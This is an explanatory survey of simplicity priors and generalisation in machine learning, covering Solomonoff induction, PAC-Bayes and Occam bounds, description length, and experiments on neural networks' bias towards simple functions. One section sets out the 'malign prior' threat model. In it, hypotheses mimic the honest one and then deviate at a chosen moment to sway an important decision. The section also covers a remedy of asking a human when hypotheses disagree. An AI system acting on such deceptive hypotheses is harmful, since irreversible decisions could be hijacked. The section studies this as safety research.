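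Adding a constant to a hypothesis's length divides its prior probability by a constant factor. Suppose hypothesis A takes 300 bits on machine $U$ and hypothesis B takes 400, so A is $2^{100}$ times as probable. Now build a machine $V$ that outputs B if its program starts with a 1, and otherwise runs the rest of the program as $U$ would. On $V$, B takes 1 bit and A takes 301, so B is $2^{300}$ times as probable. Both machines are universal, and the theorem holds for both. If each observation doubles the odds in favour of A, it takes 300 observations to make the two equally probable on $V$. That hardly matters with 60,000 labelled images, but with only a dozen measurements, the choice of machine determines which hypothesis is more probable.

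Choosing a machine means choosing a prior, and the theory gives no rule for that choice. Nobody would use $V$, but reasonable choices can also differ in which functions count as simple. The parity function, for example, has a short program in an ordinary programming language but is hard for a neural network.

### Sterkenburg's case against a universal prior

Sterkenburg argues that the Solomonoff prior isn't a neutral starting point for machine learning. He begins with two requirements for a universal predictor: it should eventually get every computable pattern right, and a computer should be able to run it.

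In 1963 Hilary Putnam showed that no computable predictor converges on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence that defeats it by choosing at each step a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can produce this sequence by running the predictor, yet the predictor never converges on it. For a predictor that always gives 0.9 to a repeat of the last bit, the result is the simple pattern 010101…. A better predictor would learn to expect the alternation, but the sequence constructed against it would then stop alternating.

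Solomonoff's approach, which Leonid Levin made rigorous, loosens the second requirement. A computer can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running more and more programs. But a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, and the ratio can rise or fall as both approximations increase. The approximate predictions converge, but nobody can tell how close they are at any point. Stopping by a fixed rule gives a computable predictor, to which Putnam's construction applies.

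A predictor that need not be computable does not need to prefer simple hypotheses. An average that gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis converges to the right predictions whatever the weights are, so it succeeds because it includes them all. Sterkenburg concludes that the theory does not support Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. An advocate could answer that the weights still affect how fast the average converges, since the guarantee allows an extra loss of up to $\log_2(1/w_i)$ bits, where $w_i$ is the weight on the true hypothesis. Any prior over infinitely many hypotheses must also give nearly all of them very little probability, since at most 1,000 can have a probability of 0.001 or more. But this holds however the hypotheses are ordered, so it is no reason to favor short programs.

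Sterkenburg's remaining premise is that what counts as simple depends on the code used to describe it. Every probability distribution corresponds to a code in which an outcome of probability $q$ takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so every predictor, even a perverse one, favours short descriptions in some code. Any computable learning method also approximates Solomonoff's under some choice of universal machine and limit on computation. The claim that networks prefer simple functions therefore justifies nothing unless one also specifies the code and gives a reason to expect real data to have short descriptions in it. Sterkenburg makes this point about *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), which measures simplicity with a standard compression algorithm. He finds the measured bias interesting but thinks the link to Solomonoff adds little.

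Sterkenburg and colleagues add that classical learning theory does connect simplicity with generalisation, but the simplicity is a property of the whole class of functions a learner can choose from. If the class is small, a bad function is unlikely to fit the data by luck, even if every function in the class is extremely complicated. Conversely, the functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ have a single parameter, but some choice of $\alpha$ will match any labelling of arbitrarily many suitably placed points.

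### No free lunch, and the reply that data are structured

The no-free-lunch theorems are the usual argument that no single bias can serve every task. In David Wolpert's 1996 version, every learner's accuracy on inputs outside the training set is exactly 50% when averaged over all possible ways of giving inputs one of two labels. For example, if 8 of 10 inputs have known labels, the other two labels could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. If these are equally likely, any guess gets one of the two right on average, whatever the first eight labels were. A textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David gives a version without averaging, in which every learner has some task on which it probably does badly although another learner does perfectly.

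Wolpert's theorem depends on a uniform prior over labellings. Like the uniform prior on sex ratios, this looks like ignorance but is a strong assumption, namely that known labels carry no information about unknown ones. Goldblum and colleagues show what this means in terms of compression. If $n$ labels are uniformly random over $C$ classes, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every classifier $p$ has an average loss (cross-entropy on those labels) of at least

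$$\ln C - \frac{\ln 2}{n}\Big(K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + \log_2\tfrac{1}{\delta} + c\Big),$$

with $c$ a small constant. For 60,000 binary labels and $\delta = 0.05$, a 1,000-bit classifier can't get below about 0.681, when guessing gives 0.693.

Real labels can be compressed with a trained classifier. The code stores the classifier and then uses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for each label, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gave to that label. Goldblum and colleagues used codes of this kind to compress the labels of two image collections and most of a set of tabular datasets far below their raw length, which would almost never be possible with uniformly random labels.

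They conclude that real tasks share enough structure for one bias to serve many of them. As a test, they rearranged tables of data from areas such as advertising and airline delays into images and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks still did well, although neighbouring pixels no longer had anything to do with each other. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends soft inductive biases over hard ones. His example is a polynomial $\sum_j w_j x^j$ with the penalty

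$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

This is a Gaussian prior whose variance shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ with each power of $x$. On three problems and at every training-set size, a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty of this kind did at least as well as both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one. Goldblum and colleagues similarly averaged the outputs of a small network that does well on small image collections and a large network that does well on large ones, penalising reliance on the large network. The combination did well on both small and large collections.

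This is a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorems, whose uniform average has little to do with real data, but a weaker answer to Sterkenburg. The compressors in these experiments are themselves neural networks, so the results show that real data have short descriptions in the networks' own code, but not why. Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that a transformer does a bounded amount of computation on each input, so there are many short algorithms it can't carry out. Its bias therefore can't simply be towards low Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite 2025 work by Damien Teney and co-workers, who found the bias of ReLU networks close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tables. Both sides agree that learning needs a bias that suits the data. How many kinds of data a given bias suits is a factual question that remains open.

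### Priors that need not be believed

A prior can be useful even if nobody believes it. Suppose a hypothesis $h$ has a true error rate above $\varepsilon$. The probability that it nevertheless gets $m$ independent examples right is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Now choose a prior $P$ before looking at the data, and allow each hypothesis a probability $\delta P(h)$ of fooling us in this way. Setting $e^{-\varepsilon m} = \delta P(h)$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a limit for each hypothesis. Since the prior sums to at most one, the probability that any hypothesis at all breaks its limit is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis that fits all $m$ examples satisfies

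$$\text{error}(h) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{m}.$$

This is the Occam bound, which *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* traces to work by David McAllester in the late 1990s. For a hypothesis that takes 1,000 bits to write down, $P(h) = 2^{-1000}$ and $\ln(1/P(h))$ is about 693. With 60,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the error is at most $(693 + 3)/60{,}000$, or about 1.2%. A table that lists all 60,000 binary labels also fits perfectly, but it takes about 60,000 bits, so its bound is about 69%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because random guessing has a lower error rate.

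The bound holds even if the prior is wrong, though a badly chosen prior makes it loose. Wilson stresses that the prior need not include the true hypothesis and that the training procedure need not use the prior. But whoever computes the bound must fix the prior before seeing the data. Someone who looked at the data first and then put all the prior on the winning hypothesis would get a worthless guarantee of 0.005%.

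The same reasoning makes the choice of machine matter much less. Anyone unsure which of 1,024 programming languages to use can split the prior evenly among them, which adds 10 bits to every hypothesis and changes the 1.2% by about a hundredth of a percentage point. A machine built around the winning hypothesis, like $V$ above, couldn't be on any list written beforehand.

The Occam bound links the description length of a single function to how well it generalises. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that such bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are short under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem. The derivation supports them. Short descriptions help because there are few of them, so few bad hypotheses can fit by luck. By the same argument, a list of $2^{1000}$ very complicated functions would get the same guarantee as the functions with 1000-bit descriptions.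 If a short hypothesis fits the data, the bound limits its error on new data, but it gives no reason to expect that such a hypothesis exists.

### PAC-Bayes

Most trained models make some errors on their training data. For these, Wilson gives a version with a square root:

$$\text{error}(h) \le \text{training error}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

With the same 1,000 bits and 60,000 examples, the added term is 7.6 percentage points, so the guarantee is much weaker than the one for a perfect fit. The bound also applies to ordinary model selection. With a uniform prior over 100 million candidate models and 20,000 validation examples, Goldblum and colleagues calculate that the selected model's true accuracy is within 3.4 points of its validation accuracy with more than 99% probability.

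PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single hypothesis with a distribution $Q$ over hypotheses, and bound the average error of hypotheses drawn from $Q$. The term $\ln(1/P(h))$ becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which measures how far $Q$ is from the prior, and a slightly larger logarithm replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$. When a weight's exact value doesn't matter, a wider $Q$ can reduce the divergence. For example, if a single weight has a standard normal prior and $Q$ is a normal distribution centred on 1, the divergence is about 10 bits when $Q$ has a standard deviation of 0.001 and 3.3 bits when it has a standard deviation of 0.1.

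For a long time such bounds were vacuous for neural networks. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy got a useful one in 2017 by searching for the $Q$ that made the bound smallest. Later work mostly compressed the trained network and used its file size as the description length. Wilson reports a 2022 result that guarantees, with 95% confidence, at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a model with millions of parameters. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs that is much harder to classify, the best bound in the 2025 paper's survey is 40.9%. These guarantees hold for the compressed network, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

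The choice of prior can determine whether there is any guarantee. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) makes this point about choosing a prompt for a language model, where there are enormously many possible prompts and often few examples. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, and there are 500 examples. Under a uniform prior, the added term exceeds 100 percentage points. If the prior is a language model that encodes the prompt in 3 bits per token, the term falls to about 46 points, which gives a weak guarantee but no longer a meaningless one.

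### Minimum description length

The minimum description length principle turns the same quantities into a rule for choosing a hypothesis. Write down the hypothesis, then write down the data with its help, and choose the hypothesis for which the total is shortest:

$$L(h) + L(D \mid h).$$

With $L(h) = -\log_2 P(h)$ and $L(D \mid h) = -\log_2 P(D \mid h)$, this is MAP estimation again, measured in bits. (Researchers also use description length to score probes.)

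Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, point out that the preferred hypothesis depends on the amount of data, because the number of bits needed to describe a hypothesis is fixed, while the number needed to encode the labels grows with every example. In a hypothetical example, a learner can tell water birds from land birds in three ways. Looking only at the background takes 100 bits to describe and uses 0.3 extra bits per label. Looking at the bird takes 1,000 bits and uses 0.1 extra bits per label. Combining the bird with detailed clues about where each photograph was taken takes 10,000 bits and uses no extra bits. The background is the best choice up to 4,500 examples, the bird from there to 90,000, and the combination after that. Only looking at the bird alone is reliable in new places, so more data can make a learner more robust and later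 less so. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on modified images of handwritten digits switched between features in the order that this reasoning predicts.

### Bounds for language models

Language models need adapted versions of these bounds because neighbouring tokens depend on one another and the loss has no upper limit. The bounds also need better compression than quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Quantisation can reach about 4 bits per parameter with little drop in accuracy, but the compressed size still grows in proportion to the size of the model, however little the model has learned.

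*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by its training process instead of its weights. An existing method, prequential coding, encodes the training data one batch at a time, using the model trained on the previous batches. A decoder can repeat the training and recover the model, but the code also has to record everything unpredictable in the data. Requential coding avoids this by using two networks. At each step, a student network generates candidate batches of text from an agreed random seed, and a teacher network trained on real data picks one for the student to learn from. Anyone with the seed can regenerate the candidates, so the code only records which one the teacher picked. If the teacher's distribution is $Q_t$ and the student's is $P_t$, this takes about $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)$ bits, which is almost zero when the distributions are nearly the same.

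Qiu and colleagues report a code of about 1 bit per parameter for language models with the best balance of size and data for their training budget. They claim the tightest bounds so far for models with billions of parameters, tighter than those from 4-bit quantisation even if quantisation is assumed to lose no accuracy. Such models are typically trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. If the tokens were independent and the loss ran from 0 to 1, the square-root term would be roughly 0.26 at 4 bits per parameter and 0.13 at 1 bit. With the bits per parameter fixed, the term would be the same for models of every size. Qiu and colleagues find that their bound instead tightens with size, because larger models become more compressible relative to their training data.

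The guarantee applies to the student, which closely tracks the teacher but isn't the same network. The bound needs only the code's length, so Qiu and colleagues calculate that length without producing the code, using about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. To produce the code, picking a batch that takes 100 bits to encode would mean generating around $2^{100}$ candidates.

The description can be shorter still when an existing model is trained further. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies training on tasks whose answers a program can check. It applies the Solomonoff prior only to the change in the weights and treats the original model as given. This is valid as long as the original model was not trained on the examples used for the bound, since otherwise the prior would depend on the data.

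### Preferences and irrationality

Under all of these bounds, a learner with a poor prior needs some extra examples. Two well-known arguments about simplicity priors involve rival hypotheses that fit the data equally well, so extra examples don't help to choose between them.

The first argument is a formal version of Bricman's worry that the simplest account of people's behaviour may miss what they value. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behaviour as a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives an action for every situation. They split it into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions, so that $p(R) = \pi$. Different pairs of planner and reward function can produce the same behaviour. For example, someone who buys a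 lottery ticket every week might want money and misjudge the odds, or might judge the odds correctly and enjoy the draw.

Many unwanted splits also produce exactly the observed behaviour:

- The person is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever $\pi$ prescribes.
- The person wants nothing, and the planner follows $\pi$ regardless.
- The person has the opposite of the true reward function and a planner that always pursues the opposite of what it is given.

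The first two splits need only a few bits more than the shortest description of $\pi$. No split can be much shorter than that, because any split that produces $\pi$ is itself a description of $\pi$. The third needs only a few bits more than the true split. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true split is probably longer than the first two, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. A simplicity prior would then favour a wrong split, and observing more behaviour could never correct the error.

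Their remedy is to add assumptions about what counts as a preference, for example that people's regrets usually point to mistakes, and they observe that people make such assumptions about one another all the time. Daniel Kokotajlo replied on LessWrong in 2019 that the claim about length is unproven, because if brains contain something like goals and a planner, describing those may be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. He also objected that the same reasoning would prevent physicists from separating the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe, which they seem able to do.

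Kokotajlo's reply is a fair challenge to the first two splits but a weaker one to the third, the reversed pair. Since all the splits predict the same behaviour, the posterior odds between them always equal the prior odds. For the reversed pair, those odds depend on only a few bits, and a change of reference machine can undo a difference that small. Evidence from inside the brain might help, but someone would still have to decide which quantity in the brain counts as a preference.

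### Whether the Solomonoff prior is malign

In the second argument, the rival hypotheses make the same predictions until an important decision depends on them. In the blog post *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Paul Christiano (2016) asks which programs would dominate the Solomonoff prior if someone used it for important predictions. Some short programs simulate universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of those universes. They might work out that somebody elsewhere makes decisions with the Solomonoff prior, and might want to influence those decisions. To do so, they would make the part of their universe that the program outputs match the data the predictor has seen so far, and then change it at a moment of their choosing.

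We would normally expect the honest hypothesis to have more weight, since it doesn't need to describe another universe first. But it has to specify the laws of physics and where in the universe the data come from, which could take many bits. Christiano suggests that the beings could save some of these bits by concentrating on the predictors whose decisions matter most. If their program were 20 bits shorter than the honest one, it would have about a million times the weight until it deviated. He calls the prior malign in this sense.

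The guarantee for averaged predictors limits the damage but doesn't remove it. If those were the only two programs, the average could lose at most about 20 bits relative to the honest one. A single confident false prediction would reach that limit and leave the impostor with almost no weight. One such error hardly matters in a weather forecast, but it may be enough to cause serious harm if the prediction guides an irreversible decision.

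Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda (2021) offer a partial remedy in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their learner imitates a human, and asks the human what to do whenever its leading hypotheses disagree. An impostor hypothesis therefore can't determine an action by itself as long as a correct model of the human is among the leaders. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the questions become rare, assuming that the prior gives a correct model enough weight to stay among the leaders.

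Other objections concern the argument's premises. Nobody can run the Solomonoff prior, and an approximation with limited compute couldn't simulate a universe long enough for anyone to evolve in it. This is one attraction of priors that also penalize running time. The 20-bit advantage is hypothetical. Nobody has estimated how many bits the honest program needs to locate its data or how many the beings would save, and both numbers depend on the reference machine, which the beings would have to guess.

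## Measuring the simplicity bias of real networks

For a single unit with one binary input, a few angles determine the function prior $P(f)$. For anything larger, researchers estimate it by sampling. They draw random weights many times and record the network's output on every possible input for each draw. The share of draws that produce a particular list of outputs estimates the probability of the function with those outputs.

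Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, measured this bias by randomly sampling the parameters of a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven bits allow 128 different inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) possible functions. If all of them were equally probable, no sample of practical size would contain the same function twice, but some functions appeared many times. The $r$-th most common function had a probability of about $1/(r \ln 2^{128})$, or $1/(89r)$, which is about 1% for the most common one. If the same rule holds for every function, the rarest has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-41}$. This last figure is an extrapolation, because even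 the largest sample, of $10^{10}$ networks, is too small to measure probabilities far below $10^{-10}$.

The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues expected this because of an upper bound that Camargo and Louis had derived with Kamal Dingle:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}.$$

Here $\tilde{K}(f)$ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network but not on $f$. One can describe a function by describing the sampling procedure and then specifying which of its results is the function. The first part is short because it only has to say "draw random weights and run the network", and the second takes about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits. So a function that the procedure produces often has a short description.

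The bound implies only that if some functions are far more probable than most, they must be simple. It doesn't prove that a network is biased, because a network that computed all functions equally often would also satisfy it. It also doesn't imply that every simple function is probable. Parity is probably an exception. It is hard for networks to learn, but its outputs form a very regular string (0110 1001 1001 0110 and so on) when the inputs are in numerical order.

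Researchers usually approximate complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is related to the methods behind zip files. It splits the string from left to right, starting a new piece whenever the string stops repeating something that came earlier, and counts the pieces. The string 010101… has three pieces: 0, 1, and everything after that. An irregular string has many. The count depends on the order of the inputs and, like any measure of simplicity, on the description language. But Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar correlations when they used the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, or the function's sensitivity to changes in the input. They also found that simpler functions were more probable in a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, where they measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between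 classes are packed around the images.

### Changing the bias

A correlation between probability and simplicity doesn't show that the simplicity bias makes networks generalise, since some other property might be responsible. A better test is to change the bias and see how generalisation changes. Chris Mingard, Henry Rees and co-workers did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, published in its final form in 2025. They again used functions of seven binary inputs, but with a ten-layer tanh network whose layers were each 40 units wide. They estimated the function prior from $10^8$ random draws of the weights, at weight scales $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 8.

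ReLU units wouldn't have worked, because their simplicity bias barely changes with the weight scale. Multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive constant mostly multiplies the output, which leaves its sign unchanged. A tanh unit is nearly linear when its input is small, but when its input is large, its output is close to −1 or 1, so it acts like a switch. Changing one input bit can flip a few units in the first layer, which flip more in the second. In the wide-network limit without biases, a small difference between two inputs slightly more than doubles with each layer at $\sigma_w = 8$, while at $\sigma_w = 1$ it doesn't grow. After ten layers at $\sigma_w = 8$, inputs that differ by one bit can have almost unrelated outputs, and the string of 128 outputs looks much more like a series of coin flips. Researchers call this the chaotic regime.

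Mingard, Rees and co-workers then trained networks from 1,000 random initialisations per target function until they fitted 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly, and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any given set of 64 labels, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the rest. On simple targets, networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ made far fewer errors than those with $\sigma_w = 8$. The function that the $\sigma_w = 1$ networks found most often was typically simpler than the target, whereas the $\sigma_w = 8$ networks typically found more complex functions. Both did badly on very complex targets.

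### Why a weaker bias isn't enough

It may seem odd that $\sigma_w = 8$ does so much damage, because even there the bias towards simplicity is enormous. Mingard, Rees and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But there are very few simple functions. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, the probability that a random network computes *some* function of complexity $K$ is

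$$P(K) \propto 2^K \cdot 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

If $\alpha = 0.8$, a function of complexity 20 is $2^{80}$ (about $10^{24}$) times as probable as one of complexity 120. But there are $2^{100}$ times as many functions of complexity 120, so a random network is about a million times as likely to compute a function of complexity 120 as one of complexity 20. The two effects cancel only at $\alpha = 1$. All levels of complexity are then equally likely in advance, and the data determine which one fits.

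The measured priors are consistent with this. At $\sigma_w = 1$, $P(K)$ was nearly flat, while at $\sigma_w = 8$ it rose steeply with complexity. In another experiment, with 100 training inputs, Mingard, Rees and co-workers discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit beyond the target's complexity, the errors of an unbiased learner increased steadily, because a higher limit allowed more wrong functions that fit the data. The errors of networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ hardly changed, since those networks rarely found very complex functions.

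Raising $\sigma_w$ changes the course of training as well as the prior, so the comparison alone can't show that the prior is to blame. The better evidence is that the prior predicts what training finds. As in the Occam bound, a function with error rate $\varepsilon$ fits $m$ random examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(K \mid S) \propto P(K)\,\big\langle(1 - \varepsilon)^m\big\rangle_K,$$

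where $S$ is the training set and the average is over the five most accurate functions of complexity $K$. Nothing in this formula refers to SGD. Yet it reproduced the main features of the complexities that SGD-trained networks arrived at, for both weight scales and for several targets and training-set sizes. If poor optimisation were the main problem at $\sigma_w = 8$, the formula should have failed there. The match concerns only how complex the learned functions are, though, and many functions share the same complexity.

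The evidence for images is less direct, because these networks are too large for anyone to calculate the posterior as in the small case. The argument therefore depends on the resemblance between the two cases. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also generalised worse as the weight scale or depth increased, and the prior on MNIST shifted towards complex functions as the weight scale increased. Corrupting a quarter or half of the training labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the more strongly biased networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all. They expect other biases, including some from SGD, to explain why some generalise better than others.

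### Architecture or SGD?

The formula treats SGD as finding functions in proportion to their prior probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues made a similar assumption for their PAC-Bayes bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10, that SGD samples close to uniformly from the weights that fit the training data. One way to test this is to find networks that fit the data without using SGD. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network labelled all the training examples correctly. This method, which they call guess and check, is exact Bayesian inference with the function prior, because it rejects every function that doesn't fit the data and returns the rest with probability proportional to $P(f)$.

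With between 2 and 32 training examples, guess and check reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. Bad solutions certainly exist: in a toy problem, Chiang and colleagues deliberately trained small networks to fit 11 examples and get five others wrong. But they suggested that such solutions occupy little of the weight space, and that weights which generalise well occupy much more of it, so almost any search will find them. This is the volume hypothesis. (Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, study a related quantity, the local volume around one trained network.)

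Peleg and Hein (2024) found in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the two methods had tied largely because SGD started from poor initial weights. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, using 16 examples. With initial weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With the smaller initial weights that engineers normally use, SGD rose to 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

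The reason is that large weights produce extreme outputs. Once such a network labels its training examples correctly, the loss and gradient are close to zero, so SGD practically stops, even if some examples are only just on the right side of the boundary. Large weights don't affect guess and check, because rescaling a ReLU layer doesn't change any labels. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, which already fitted the data perfectly, and SGD improved almost all of them. So, at least with 16 examples, the best solutions make up a small part of the networks that fit.

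Peleg and Hein also dispute how Chiang and colleagues compared networks of different widths. Rescaling the weights changes the loss but not the predicted labels, so the loss must be normalised before it can be used to compare networks. Chiang and colleagues divided the output by the size of the weights and found that wider random networks generalised better at a given normalised loss. Peleg and Hein divided by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input and found the opposite. For their main results they therefore used plain test accuracy, which needs no normalisation. Widening the networks improved SGD but left guess and check almost unchanged, and the fraction of random networks that fitted the data also stayed the same. Adding layers made guess and check worse, and made SGD worse or left it about the same. They conclude that, with few examples, the benefit of width comes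 from SGD and the harm of depth from the architecture.

That conclusion doesn't always hold. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network built from products of matrices, guess and check generalises worse as width increases but better as depth increases.

### Random networks with more training data

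Guess and check soon takes too much computation. If a network's outputs were coin flips, it would fit 32 binary labels about once in four billion tries, and each further example would double the number of tries needed. Real networks need fewer tries on easy tasks, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Statistical physics offers methods for estimating very small volumes. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated the weights as a physical system and simulated its motion to estimate how much of the weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. (Physicists call the logarithm of such a volume entropy.) In many tasks, most of the volume at low training loss belonged to networks that generalised at least as well as SGD-trained networks. The published version, *High entropy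 advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), adds that the high-entropy advantage is more pronounced in narrower networks.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tried to reconcile these results with those of Peleg and Hein. They suspected that the results differed because of the amount of training data, and tested this with 30, 300 and 600 images from two ten-class datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Every weight in their networks was either −1 or 1, so measuring volume meant counting networks. The smallest network had about 76,000 weights, so there were about $2^{76{,}000}$ possible settings.

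They estimated the counts with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which walks randomly through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate $g$ of how many settings have each pair of training and test accuracies. It accepts a move with probability $g(\text{old pair})/g(\text{new pair})$, or always if that ratio exceeds one. After each proposed move, it raises the estimate for the current pair. This pushes the walk away from common pairs and towards rare ones, such as those with perfect training accuracy. Once the walk visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. The longest run took 645 hours, or about 27 days.

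Each cell below gives three test accuracies in percent. The first is the most common accuracy among all networks that fit the training data. The second is the average for gradient descent on the whole training set at each step, and the third is the average for SGD on small batches.

| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
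| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

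Gradient training did better in every case, but its lead generally shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD matters most when data are scarce, and that with more data a typical network that fits the training data comes close to what SGD finds. All 12 gaps narrowed between 30 and 300 examples, but four widened between 300 and 600.

The gap in accuracy should also narrow somewhat as all the accuracies rise towards 100%. Measured by the percentage reduction in errors, gradient descent's advantage over the typical random fit grew on MNIST but shrank on Fashion-MNIST. With the base network, it made 42% fewer errors on MNIST at 30 examples and 54% fewer at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the reduction fell from 40% to 28%. The deeper and wider networks show the same pattern.

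The amount of data probably doesn't explain what Yang and colleagues found either. Their training sets were small too, with 250 images for MNIST and 40 data points in another task. At 300 MNIST images, random networks in the table trail gradient training by 6.5 to 16.6 points. Some other difference must matter, possibly the criterion for a good fit. Pakman and colleagues count every network that labels the training examples correctly, whereas Yang and colleagues look at networks with low training loss, which may exclude those that only just get the examples right. Pakman and colleagues also allow each weight only two values. They say that their networks differ from typical ones and that they aren't trying to model modern large-scale training. Their wider random networks beat the base ones in five of six comparisons, which differs from the effect of width that Peleg and Hein reported.

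Still, more data should help random networks, because each new example removes proportionally more of the bad functions than of the good ones. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, illustrate this with ordinary networks on MNIST. Weights learned from all 60,000 images also fit a 1% subset, but training on the subset alone never leads to such weights. Their explanation is that good solutions take up a tiny part of the volume of weights that fit a small dataset, and a relatively larger part as data is added.

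Both the architecture and gradient training seem to contribute to accuracy. In Peleg and Hein's test with 16 examples, random networks that fitted the data were right about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the MNIST base network with 600 examples, the typical random fit was right 75% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. These networks were found without SGD, so it can't have produced the gains over guessing. In both cases, gradient training added 13.5 points, which the function prior alone doesn't explain. Nobody has made a comparable measurement on networks as large as those used in practice.

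Pakman and colleagues add that volume and simplicity bias are compatible explanations of generalisation. Whether a set of weights generalises well depends on the target function, so no region of weight space is good for every task. If the prior gives simple functions most of the volume and the target is simple, good solutions will have a large volume. If the target is complicated, the same prior gives most of the volume to functions that don't match it.

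### Different architectures, different biases

Architectures also differ in how strongly they favour simple functions. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reviews work by Damien Teney and co-workers, who proposed in 2024 that simplicity bias depends on particular components, including the activation function, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's activations). In 2025 they used special activation functions to design networks that favour complex functions instead. This agrees with the tanh experiments, where changing the weight scale alone weakened the bias.

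A strong simplicity bias can also be harmful, for instance if it leads a network to classify birds by the background of the photograph. According to Paren, Harshay Shah and co-workers showed in 2020 that networks can rely entirely on the simplest feature, and that this bias can hurt generalisation even when the simpler feature is less predictive.

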